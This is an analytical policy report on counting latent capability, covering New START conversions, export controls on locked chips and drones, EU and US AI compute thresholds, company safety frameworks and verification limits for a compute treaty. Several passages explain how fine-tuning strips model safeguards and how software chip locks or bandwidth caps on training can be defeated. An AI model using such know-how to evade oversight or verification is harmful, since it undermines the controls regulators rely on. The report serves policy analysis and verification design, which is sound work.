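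It is less clear whether Russia had a veto. While the air force was still working out its method, Major General William Chambers told reporters that the conversion "has to be approved by both parties", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the protocol required only that the other side be able to confirm the result. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Acton and Vaddi conclude that the United States acted in good faith over the tubes but would probably have objected if the roles had been reversed. That seems fair, since the American method was on the protocol's list but gave Russia little assurance about what would happen after the treaty.

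The United States and Russia had a smaller dispute over four training silos at American missile bases. The United States had reported them as training launchers under START I but stopped doing so under New START, arguing that they were replicas that could not launch a missile. Russia called this an arbitrary change of name. The American position was sound if the silos could not launch anything, and a visit could have settled whether they could.

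### What it would take to reverse the conversions

Now that New START has ended, the cost of reversing the conversions matters in practice. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) cites an air force estimate of $4.5 million to restore nuclear capability to about 30 B-52s, or about $150,000 each. Of the 41 converted aircraft, 30 are in service, ten are in storage and one has crashed. An official in the B-52 programme called the work relatively easy, but the congressman Adam Smith said in 2024 that it would cost a great deal of money. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at a think tank close to the air force, described the partial conversion of the fleet as a hedge against future uncertainty.

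Restoring the 30 would increase the number of nuclear-capable B-52s in service from 46 to 76. Each can carry 20 cruise missiles, so their combined capacity would rise from 920 to 1,520. But Scappatura and Tanter put the number of nuclear cruise missiles assigned to the B-52s at about 500, fewer than the 46 aircraft can already carry. The conversions would therefore add little to the number of weapons the force could launch at once until the air force had more missiles.

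A December 2024 law allows the air force to restore the bombers now that the treaty has ended, with a deadline of December 2029 if it chooses to go ahead. After the treaty expired, the command responsible for the bombers told TWZ that it could convert the entire fleet if the president ordered it, but it announced no plan to do so.

Reopening the tubes takes more work. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* reports that a congressional commission called for reopening them and reconverting some of the bombers in 2023. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for the tubes, which the Pentagon could not commit before March 2026, the month after the treaty was due to expire. The Department of War's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* adds $60 million from the regular budget.

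The combined $122 million comes to about $2.2 million per tube, but some of it is for other purposes, such as railcars for moving missiles and help for suppliers of ageing parts, and the full job may cost more. The money for the tubes pays for repairing and replacing components and for engineers to develop and prove a procedure. If the navy still has to work out how to reverse the change, it cannot reactivate the tubes quickly. The Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take several months, if not years, and to meet significant opposition inside the government.

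The navy does not appear to have put any of the tubes back into service by the autumn of 2026. In March the head of US Strategic Command still counted 20 tubes on each of the 14 submarines, or 280 in all, according to Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026). In October, Howard's *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (2026) also gave 20 operational tubes per submarine. Senior officials who previewed a review of nuclear forces in August did not directly address whether the deployed strategic force would grow, according to Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

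If the navy reopened all 56 tubes and loaded each with a missile carrying eight warheads, the tubes would hold 448 warheads. Russia was right that this capacity still existed. But reversing the conversions has turned out to need money, engineering and a political decision, and the preparations have been public from the start. The bombers offer much less protection against reversal, because spending $150,000 and changing some wiring could go unnoticed in routine maintenance.

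### Export rules for locked functions

Governments that control exports regularly encounter products with locked functions, because manufacturers often sell one product in versions that differ only in what the software allows. Two international control lists have rules for such products.

About 40 countries use the Wassenaar Arrangement to coordinate controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. Its list covers equipment with strong encryption, which for common methods means keys longer than 56 bits. A manufacturer might ship a router with the encryption built in but switched off until the customer buys a licence. The list covers that router if its encryption is usable, has already been activated, or could be activated by any means other than secure "cryptographic activation".

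The list limits that exception to activation mechanisms that the manufacturer built and that are tied uniquely to one item or one customer. Examples are a digitally signed certificate and a licence key that works only with a particular serial number. A router therefore counts from the day it leaves the factory if any user can switch on its encryption from a menu, but dormant encryption doesn't make it count if that router needs its own key from the manufacturer.

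The list also controls products and programs designed to turn an uncontrolled item into a controlled one by cryptographic activation. Sending someone the key can therefore require an export licence even when sending the locked router did not.

This arrangement is practical when the manufacturer holds the keys and answers to a government that wants the rule to work. It offers no protection if the government under inspection issues the keys. It also depends heavily on the word "secure", but the definition describes how a key is assigned and sets no standard for resistance to attack. A lock that a competent engineer could break in an afternoon ought to fail, but that decision is left to licensing officials.

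The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of 35 countries, mostly ignores limits on how a system is used. It applies its strictest controls to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. It defines range as the greatest distance the system can travel in stable flight, based on its design and a full load of fuel. Officials must disregard external factors such as operational restrictions and the reach of data links. For a drone, they calculate the range of a one-way flight at the most fuel-efficient speed and height.

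Under the regime, a drone that can carry 500 kg and has enough fuel for 1,500 km has a range of 1,500 km, even if it loses contact with its operator after 200 km. An importer could install a satellite link or program a route in advance, and the definition of range treats the drone as if this had already been done. Governments are also supposed to consider whether a buyer could trade payload for range. A rocket that carries 800 kg for 250 km may well carry 500 kg beyond 300 km, so it could still fall into the strictest category even if its brochure lists only the 250 km range.

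SALT II used a similar method for cruise missiles. It defined a missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. If either side had flown one missile of a type beyond 600 km, every missile of that type counted as long-range.

These definitions are harder to apply to software inside the weapon. If a rocket's flight computer shuts down the engine early so that the rocket lands at 290 km, the exporter could argue that the program is part of the design and not an external restriction. The better reading is that range should be judged on a full load of fuel, because the regime's test is maximum capability and software does not change how much fuel the tanks hold. But the definition does not mention software, so a drafter who wanted to be sure would have to add it.

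Under both lists, an exporter applies for a licence from its own government, which can demand the design documents before granting it. New START's inspectors could not do this. An engineer can also calculate fuel capacity and engine performance, because they are physical quantities.

### Drones that could choose their own targets

Remotely piloted weapons are a newer example of the same difficulty. A small attack drone has a camera, a motor, a radio and an explosive, and a person watching the video picks the target and steers. If the drone also has a suitable processor, software that recognises vehicles or people could let it do both jobs alone, and it would look the same. Some weapons can already operate either way. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships, can find and shoot at incoming missiles automatically or let its crew decide whether to fire.

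The US military's policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes systems that a person supervises and can override. Because the definition uses the word "can", it covers a weapon with an automatic mode that its crew seldom uses. It is much less clear whether it covers a piloted drone that would first need new software, because the definition does not specify how much a system may be changed before judging what it can do.

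International talks on lethal autonomous weapons have been slow to settle even a basic definition. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement on these weapons. The group had to work by consensus, so any one country could block it, and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of that year. The experts' task was narrower, because governments would still have to negotiate the treaty itself.

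The group's draft text from 2025 also describes these weapons by what they can do without human intervention. If a treaty kept that wording, an inspector who found a piloted drone would need to examine its software, and its owner could replace the software after the inspector left. Negotiators could instead require a physical difference, as SALT II did, such as the lack of a processor powerful enough to recognise targets. Inspectors would find this hard to check without opening the drone, and processors keep getting smaller and cheaper. A rule that counted every armed drone with a camera and a capable processor would be easier to apply but would also cover many drones that armies intend to keep under a pilot's control.

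## Do AI laws and company safety policies count latent capability?

AI laws in the European Union, California and New York determine which models are regulated mainly by training compute, so a fine-tune that uses little compute hardly affects whether a model is covered. Latent capability matters more in the tests that the largest developers run. The EU's code of practice calls for those developers to test what a misuser could get out of a model, and some companies promise something similar in their policies. Neither the compute criteria nor the tests deal well with a smaller model that someone other than its developer has improved.

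### The EU's running total

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it on the EU market under their own name. Heavier duties, such as testing for severe risks and reporting serious incidents, apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

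The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count all compute the provider spends on training after the start of the large pretraining run toward the same model's total, even after release. If a provider pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning a year later, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the compute threshold.

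The total includes the compute used to generate unpublished training data. A developer who generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model used for distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A small model distilled from a very large one therefore adds little to the total, although it may gain much of the parent's skill. Prompts and tools add nothing, as with any limit on training compute.

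Providers' estimates of training compute may also be off by up to 30%. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25, and a fine-tune using 1% of the original training compute would fall well within that allowance.

The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider of a model above the threshold can use test results or forecasts to argue that the model is not that capable. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for exclusion, so a model that has a dangerous skill but refuses to use it stays in the regulated group.

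The Act takes nearly the opposite approach to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a system's classification depends on the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under draft guidance from May 2026, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable must explicitly exclude high-risk uses, or the system counts as high-risk.

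### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another company's model may become the provider of a new one. In principle this depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice the Commission uses compute as its indicator, and the modifier becomes a provider if

M > C / 3

M is the compute used for the modification, and C is the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier does not know C and cannot estimate it, a fixed number replaces C / 3, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

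A hypothetical open-weight model has 30 billion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, C is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

- A software company trains the model on another 4 trillion tokens of text in European languages. This takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 40% of C, so the company becomes a provider.
- A small group fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of virology papers and laboratory protocols. This takes 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.001% of C, so the group does not become a provider. It would have to use about 33,000 times as much compute to meet the test.

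The number of weights cancels out, so for ordinary training of the whole model the test only compares token counts, and the threshold here is 3.3 trillion tokens. The software company has to document its changes and the data it used, while the virology group has no duties as a provider, even if its model is now the more dangerous of the two.

The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. In its guidelines, it acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

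For models with systemic risk, the one-third threshold also divides responsibility between the original provider and the modifier. The guidelines justify it partly on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is reasonable because it knows the model best and already has to assess the risks throughout the model's life.

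This arrangement leaves a gap for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the Act presumes systemic risk. If a different company does the same additional training, it uses only 31% of the original compute, so it does not become a provider. The resulting model is identical, but nobody has to assess its systemic risk unless the Commission intervenes.

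### What the EU's code asks of tests

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes much closer to counting latent capability. Independent experts led the drafting. Providers of models with systemic risk can choose to follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2026.

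Companies that sign the code agree to use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art, and the code lists fine-tuning as an example. Their testers must be able to elicit as much from the model as the misusers in each risk scenario could, and must give it the tools it is likely to have in normal use. In effect, each scenario has its own reference budget. But the code doesn't specify amounts of computing, data or money, so two companies could assume very different budgets for the same threat.

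Testers should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 working days is adequate for most tests.

Each company sets capability levels in advance, then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for incomplete elicitation, improvements after the test and circumvented safeguards. The company chooses the size of the margin, which must be "appropriate". This leaves a lot of room for disagreement, since AISI's hacking results changed about sevenfold when only the token budget changed.

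The code requires safeguards to withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the company will release the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights can therefore hardly rely on the model refusing requests. The code's remedies also include withdrawing or recalling a model, but these don't help once the weights are public.

The code requires companies to update their risk report when further training, new tools or more computing power per answer materially change what a model can do. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before offering the changed model to customers. Better test methods can also trigger an update, so a company could raise its estimate of a model's capability even though the model has not changed. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when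 they will release a more capable model within a month.

Under the code, a company can skip outside testing and the six-monthly update for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the assessed one on quick benchmarks. This is a weak test of latent capability, because two models with equal scores may respond very differently to fine-tuning. The code partly addresses this by also requiring that the company know of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk.

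### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore cannot avoid the law by splitting its training into a run of 7 × 10^25 operations and a later one of 5 × 10^25. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified version of a covered model, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

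SB 53 largely leaves out modifications made by anyone other than the model's original developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law regulates companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a covered model. The statute also requires the developer itself to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Someone who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it for $1,000 is not a frontier developer under this definition.

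SB 53's definition does not mention distillation, but the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act did. JD Supra reports that this version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. If an hour on an H100 costs $2 and the chip runs at half its peak speed, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations. The distillation clause would then have covered some models trained with less than a twentieth of the operations in the main threshold.

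Lawmakers then replaced much of the text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final law follows California's law in which models it covers, so the distillation clause appears to be gone. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further. One draft, summarised by LegiPlex, let a developer declare a model safe only after reasonably excluding hazardous capabilities, with a margin for safety and for "the possibility of posttraining modifications". This was a direct attempt to count latent capability, although it did not say how large a modification to consider. A later version, described in the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.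 That is 30% of the compute used to train a model at the main threshold, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much compute.

The federal government also considered latent capability for a time. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined a dual-use foundation model partly as one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous skills. It also asked for a study of the risks of people fine-tuning published models or removing their safeguards. In the resulting July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor these risks but not yet restrict open weights. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

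### Company policies

SB 53 and the EU code rely on safety frameworks, in which companies say how they will test models and act on the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed frameworks for five of eight leading developers in November 2025. It listed none for the other three, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, where a missing policy matters most.

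The 2025 frameworks of four American developers differed in how they treated latent capability:

- Anthropic's version 2.2 called for testing models without their safety training and considering what realistic attackers could add through fine-tuning, scaffolding and expert prompting. It required a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines compute with better training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.
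- OpenAI's version 2 aimed to estimate what the attacker in each scenario could extract, using a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best available scaffolding. Publishing the weights, or letting customers fine-tune the model, could require a new assessment.
- Google DeepMind's version 3.0 used early-warning tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. The gap between the alert and that level serves as a margin.
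- Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, asked in version 1.1 whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This compares the model with what attackers can already get, so each dangerous model that someone else releases makes the test easier to pass.

Anthropic's six-month trigger is the most useful of these for latent capability, because it covers improvements that use too little compute to noticeably change a compute total. Under all four frameworks, the company largely decided what budget to assume for an attacker.

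Actual testing can be more or less rigorous than the policy. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss was more demanding than anything in SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the EU code with what developers reported about their models. Its examples include flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts at a task in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Both measures reveal more of what a model can already do, but neither shows what the model could learn from new training.

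*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes thresholds and margins.

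The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, and Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, not the quality of the tests. Their more important finding for a counting rule is that companies often use phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but few actions would clearly violate a vague framework.

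The scores apply to the 2025 versions of the policies. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments in earlier revisions, so the individual percentages may not hold for the policies of late 2026.

### Compute spent and capability gained

How a rule treats the two hypothetical fine-tunes depends heavily on what it counts. The table assumes that the virology training gives the model a dangerous skill and that the language training does not. The last two rows also assume that the original model was large enough for the rule to apply.

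| Rule | What it counts | Language training, 40% of original compute | Virology fine-tune, 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU test for modifiers | Compute spent on the change | Modifier becomes a provider | No new duties |
| SB 53 | Compute used by the developer, above 10^26 | Modifier not covered | Modifier not covered |
| EU code of practice | Capability that a relevant misuser could bring out | Little effect on the result | Original developer should allow for it |
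| Draft of SB 1047 | Hazardous capability, allowing for later modifications | Little effect on the result | Original developer had to allow for it |

A developer can estimate a model's total training compute before training begins. The European Commission considers the total reasonably straightforward to work out, although it is still looking for other measures that smaller companies could apply easily. A capability estimate comes later, costs more and involves judgement. The EU uses compute to decide who must run serious tests and capability to decide what the tests should look for. This is sensible as long as the dangerous models are above the compute threshold.

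That condition is getting harder to meet. Distillation and better training methods put more capability into models below the threshold, while growth in computing pushes less remarkable models above it. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold and to explore thresholds based on capability. Raising the compute threshold would exempt ordinary models, but also more of the smaller models that a cheap fine-tune could make dangerous, so it would need a capability test alongside it.

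## What would a compute agreement have to count?

The compute criteria in AI laws apply to what a company declares about its own models. Rival states would want to limit things they can check for themselves, such as the chips a country holds, the compute used in one training run, or the work a data centre does. Each limit leaves room for latent capability. The owner of a locked chip may be able to restore its full speed, the holder of a finished model can train it further, and a data centre that answers users' questions can start training a new model. An agreement can deal with chips fairly easily by counting each at its full speed, but small fine-tunes are much harder to catch with any of the three limits.

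### How export controls measure a chip

The US controls on exports to China have the most developed rules for counting AI chips. They combine a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic into one number, its total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × b

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations, and b is the number of bits in each number multiplied. An H100 can do about 495 trillion of these steps a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same.

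The controls use the chip's maximum theoretical speed, defined as the highest figure the manufacturer advertises. Every H100 therefore counts the same, even if its owner runs it slowly or never installs it. This is attribution by type, as in the arms treaties, but it depends on the manufacturer describing the chip honestly.

The first version, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It included the second condition because training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results. That condition already took latent capability into account, since it also covered chips that were "programmable to have" that rate. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second but kept most or all of their arithmetic speed.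 Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

The new chips complied, but they were still good for training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that the slower links mattered less.

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the condition on data exchange, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself. That would have left manufacturers another way out. They could have sold several small chips, each below 4,800, for the buyer to join together. The department therefore added a measure of performance density:

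PD = TPP / A

A is the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. The H100's processor has an area of 814 mm², which gives a density of 19.5. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, but the density would still be 19.5. The 2023 rule covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it would apply to all four. Chips somewhat below these values fall into a second, less strictly controlled group.

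Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just outside both groups. It has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, while the second group begins at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for slower chips. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that manufacturers legally shipped more than a million China-specific chips that only just met the rules. The H20 reportedly uses the H100's processor design with many of its circuits disabled. Disabled circuits still count towards the chip's area, so switching them off lowers the density as well as the TPP. The density limit guards against buyers combining small chips, but it doesn't prevent someone from reactivating disabled circuits in a large one.

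TPP is also a poor measure of how well a chip runs models for users, which often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. The H20 reads memory faster than the H100. Memory speed also matters for further training, because in reinforcement learning the chips spend most of their time generating a model's attempts at problems.

A limit on each chip doesn't cap a country's total. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in *The H20 Problem* that three Chinese firms had ordered over 1.3 million H20s. Measured by total processing performance, those equal about 194,000 H100s. Nvidia's planned B30A raised the same problem. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) reported that the chip would offer half the performance of Nvidia's best chip at half the price. A buyer could get the same computing power for the same money by ordering twice as many.

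An agreement on chips held would therefore have to add them up. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, which Scher and colleagues calculate from TPP and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calculates from the number of 8-bit operations each chip can theoretically perform. Both methods use peak speed. Scher and colleagues also require monitoring of any chips above their size limit that "could be configured" to train or run AI, whatever their current use. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, much as START I kept counting empty silos.

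### Locks in software and in silicon

Nvidia has tried to restrict a chip with software before. In February 2021 it released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card, with a limiter that detected when the card was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its mining speed. Miners had been buying up cards, and Nvidia wanted these to go to gamers. The company said nobody could remove the limiter, because the driver (the software that runs the card), the chip and the card's firmware checked one another through a "secure handshake".

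Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally disabled the limiter in some configurations by publishing a test driver that contained code meant for internal use. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. Nvidia later put limiters on more of its cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed.

The lock opened without the handshake failing, because the card accepted the faulty driver as genuine Nvidia software. A lock on AI chips would have the same weakness, since one release from whoever signs the software could unlock every chip of a type at once.

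Manufacturers can also disable circuits physically, typically by burning out microscopic fuses inside the chip. They often do this so that they can sell a large chip with a few flawed circuits as a slower model. Whether software can reverse the change depends on what the fuse does. If the fuse only stores a setting that the firmware reads when the chip starts, altered firmware may be able to ignore it. If burning the fuse breaks the circuit's power or signal line, no program can restore the connection. Someone would have to repair each chip individually with laboratory equipment, and the restored circuit might still be faulty.

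Users have re-enabled disabled circuits before. In late 2010, owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 graphics card found that installing the firmware of the more expensive HD 6970 switched on processing units that AMD had disabled. AMD had meant the two cards to perform differently, but on many HD 6950s only the firmware kept the extra units off.

| Way of limiting the chip | What restores full speed | How many chips at a time |
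|---|---|---|
| Limit in the driver | A different driver | All chips of the type |
| Limit in the firmware | New firmware, signed by the manufacturer or altered by an attacker | Potentially all chips of the type |
| Fuse that stores a setting | Firmware that ignores the setting, if the design allows it | Potentially all chips of the type |
| Fuse that breaks a connection | Laboratory repair, if it is possible at all | One |

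Only the last of these gives a good reason to count a chip at its reduced speed. In the other cases, the full speed is latent capability that one piece of software could unlock across a country's entire stock of chips.

Researchers are trying to build stronger locks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a design in which a separate processor, inside an enclosure that would reveal tampering, checks whether the AI chip is following agreed rules. The design could also add up the FLOP performed by many chips working together. The paper lists both the enclosure and the trustworthy processor as future work. Such a lock might eventually justify a lower count, at least while inspectors could confirm that the enclosures were intact.

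### From serving users to training

The same chips can serve users and train models. An agreement that allowed existing AI services but banned new training would therefore have to account for how easily a data centre could switch from one to the other.

Training a model takes more memory than running it. A model with 70 billion weights can run with one byte per weight, or 70 gigabytes, which just fits on a single H100. A common training method also stores corrections to the weights and running averages of those corrections. This brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.1 terabytes, which requires at least 14 H100s. The operator has to spread the model over more chips to train it, but a large data centre has plenty.

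Training also needs a much faster network than serving users does. In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of the model work on different data and combine their corrections after every step. Copies that serve users don't need to communicate with one another. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the network traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Each copy would send and receive about 1.3 terabytes per training step, or roughly 10^11 bytes a second in each direction. A group of 72 chips serving users would need only about 10^6 bytes a second.

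Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured this difference on a small scale, using two servers with two A100s each. Training sent about a gigabyte a second between the servers, while serving sent about 10 kilobytes, a 100,000-fold difference. They concluded that a limit of one megabyte a second would stop their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time but still leave room for serving text, images and video. Image generation came closest to the limit, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so an agreement would need an exception for that.

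The obvious way around such a limit is to communicate less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone for hundreds of steps before the servers combine their results. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts still reached 150 to 200 megabytes a second, well above the limit. The test used a model of only 8 billion weights, and better methods may need less communication.

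How long a conversion takes depends mostly on whether the fast network is already there. If it is, the operator only has to stop the service, load the training software and data, and assign the chips to training. A company that already trains models on similar equipment could probably do this within hours or days. If the data centre has only slow links, the operator has to install switches, cables and perhaps network cards for thousands of chips. That probably takes weeks if the parts are in stock and months if they are on order. These are rough estimates, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic and did not time a conversion.

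The limit should therefore be physical where possible. A software bandwidth cap is a lock like Nvidia's, and an administrator can remove it in minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their own software version as trivial to fool, because the monitored operator controls the computer that reports the traffic. Leaving out the fast network, or fitting cables and switches that cannot carry more data than the limit allows, forces the operator to do visible work before exceeding it.

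Even a physical limit on the links between groups of chips does little to prevent small changes to a model. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 16 H100s for their 26-minute fine-tune, so it would fit inside one group of 72 chips and not use the restricted links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that reinforcement learning and LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, need less communication than pretraining. At one megabyte a second, sending a full new version of DeepSeek-R1 at one byte per weight would take almost eight days, but a small correction could arrive in seconds. The 13-number correction of Morris and colleagues would take 26 bytes to send.

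### How soon could a declared cluster pass a cap?

Suppose a company has declared a cluster of 1,000 H100s that serves users, and an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If the company secretly starts to train a new model, the time to reach the cap is

t = C / (N × P × u × 86,400)

where t is in days, C is the cap in FLOP, N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is the share of that peak achieved in practice, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The example assumes that:

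- the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, for which P is 1.979 × 10^15
- u is 50%, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic
- all 1,000 chips train around the clock without failures
- the fast network is in place and the training software is ready
- the model starts from nothing, and only its own training counts.

The cluster then performs about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day and passes the cap after 11.7 days. With 16-bit arithmetic at 30% of peak, it would need 39 days. If limits on the network slowed training a hundredfold, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider a reasonable aim, passing the cap would take 3.2 years instead of 11.7 days.

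The table uses the original assumptions for other clusters and for the two lower limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 10^23 FLOP (limit on later training) | 10^24 FLOP (ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.7 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

For the largest cluster, preparing the software would take longer than the forbidden run. Under a cap on FLOP, other states would have almost no time to react to a site of that size, so the time needed to convert the site becomes the main safeguard. Passing the cap does not by itself produce a dangerous model, and the time needed to produce one is the breakout time.

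### The limits on training in the Institute's draft

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 defines a training run to include any process that adjusts a model's weights, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Operators must count FLOP as the 16-bit equivalent or as the total in the format the chips use, whichever is higher, so they can't lower the total by choosing a different number format.

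To get approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over the code and give supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can grant exceptions to the ban on larger runs, such as for medical technology.

The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for later training directly addresses latent capability. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty cannot stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit is 2% of its original compute. That is much stricter than the EU's threshold, which treats a modifier as a provider at one-third of the original compute,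 but it still allows more compute than a typical fine-tune uses, according to Davidson and colleagues.

A small fine-tune uses far less compute than even the lowest threshold. The fine-tune by Muennighoff and colleagues used about a four-hundredth of the amount that requires approval. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a 70-billion-weight model on about 24 billion tokens, nearly 80 times as much text as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood in fine-tuning.

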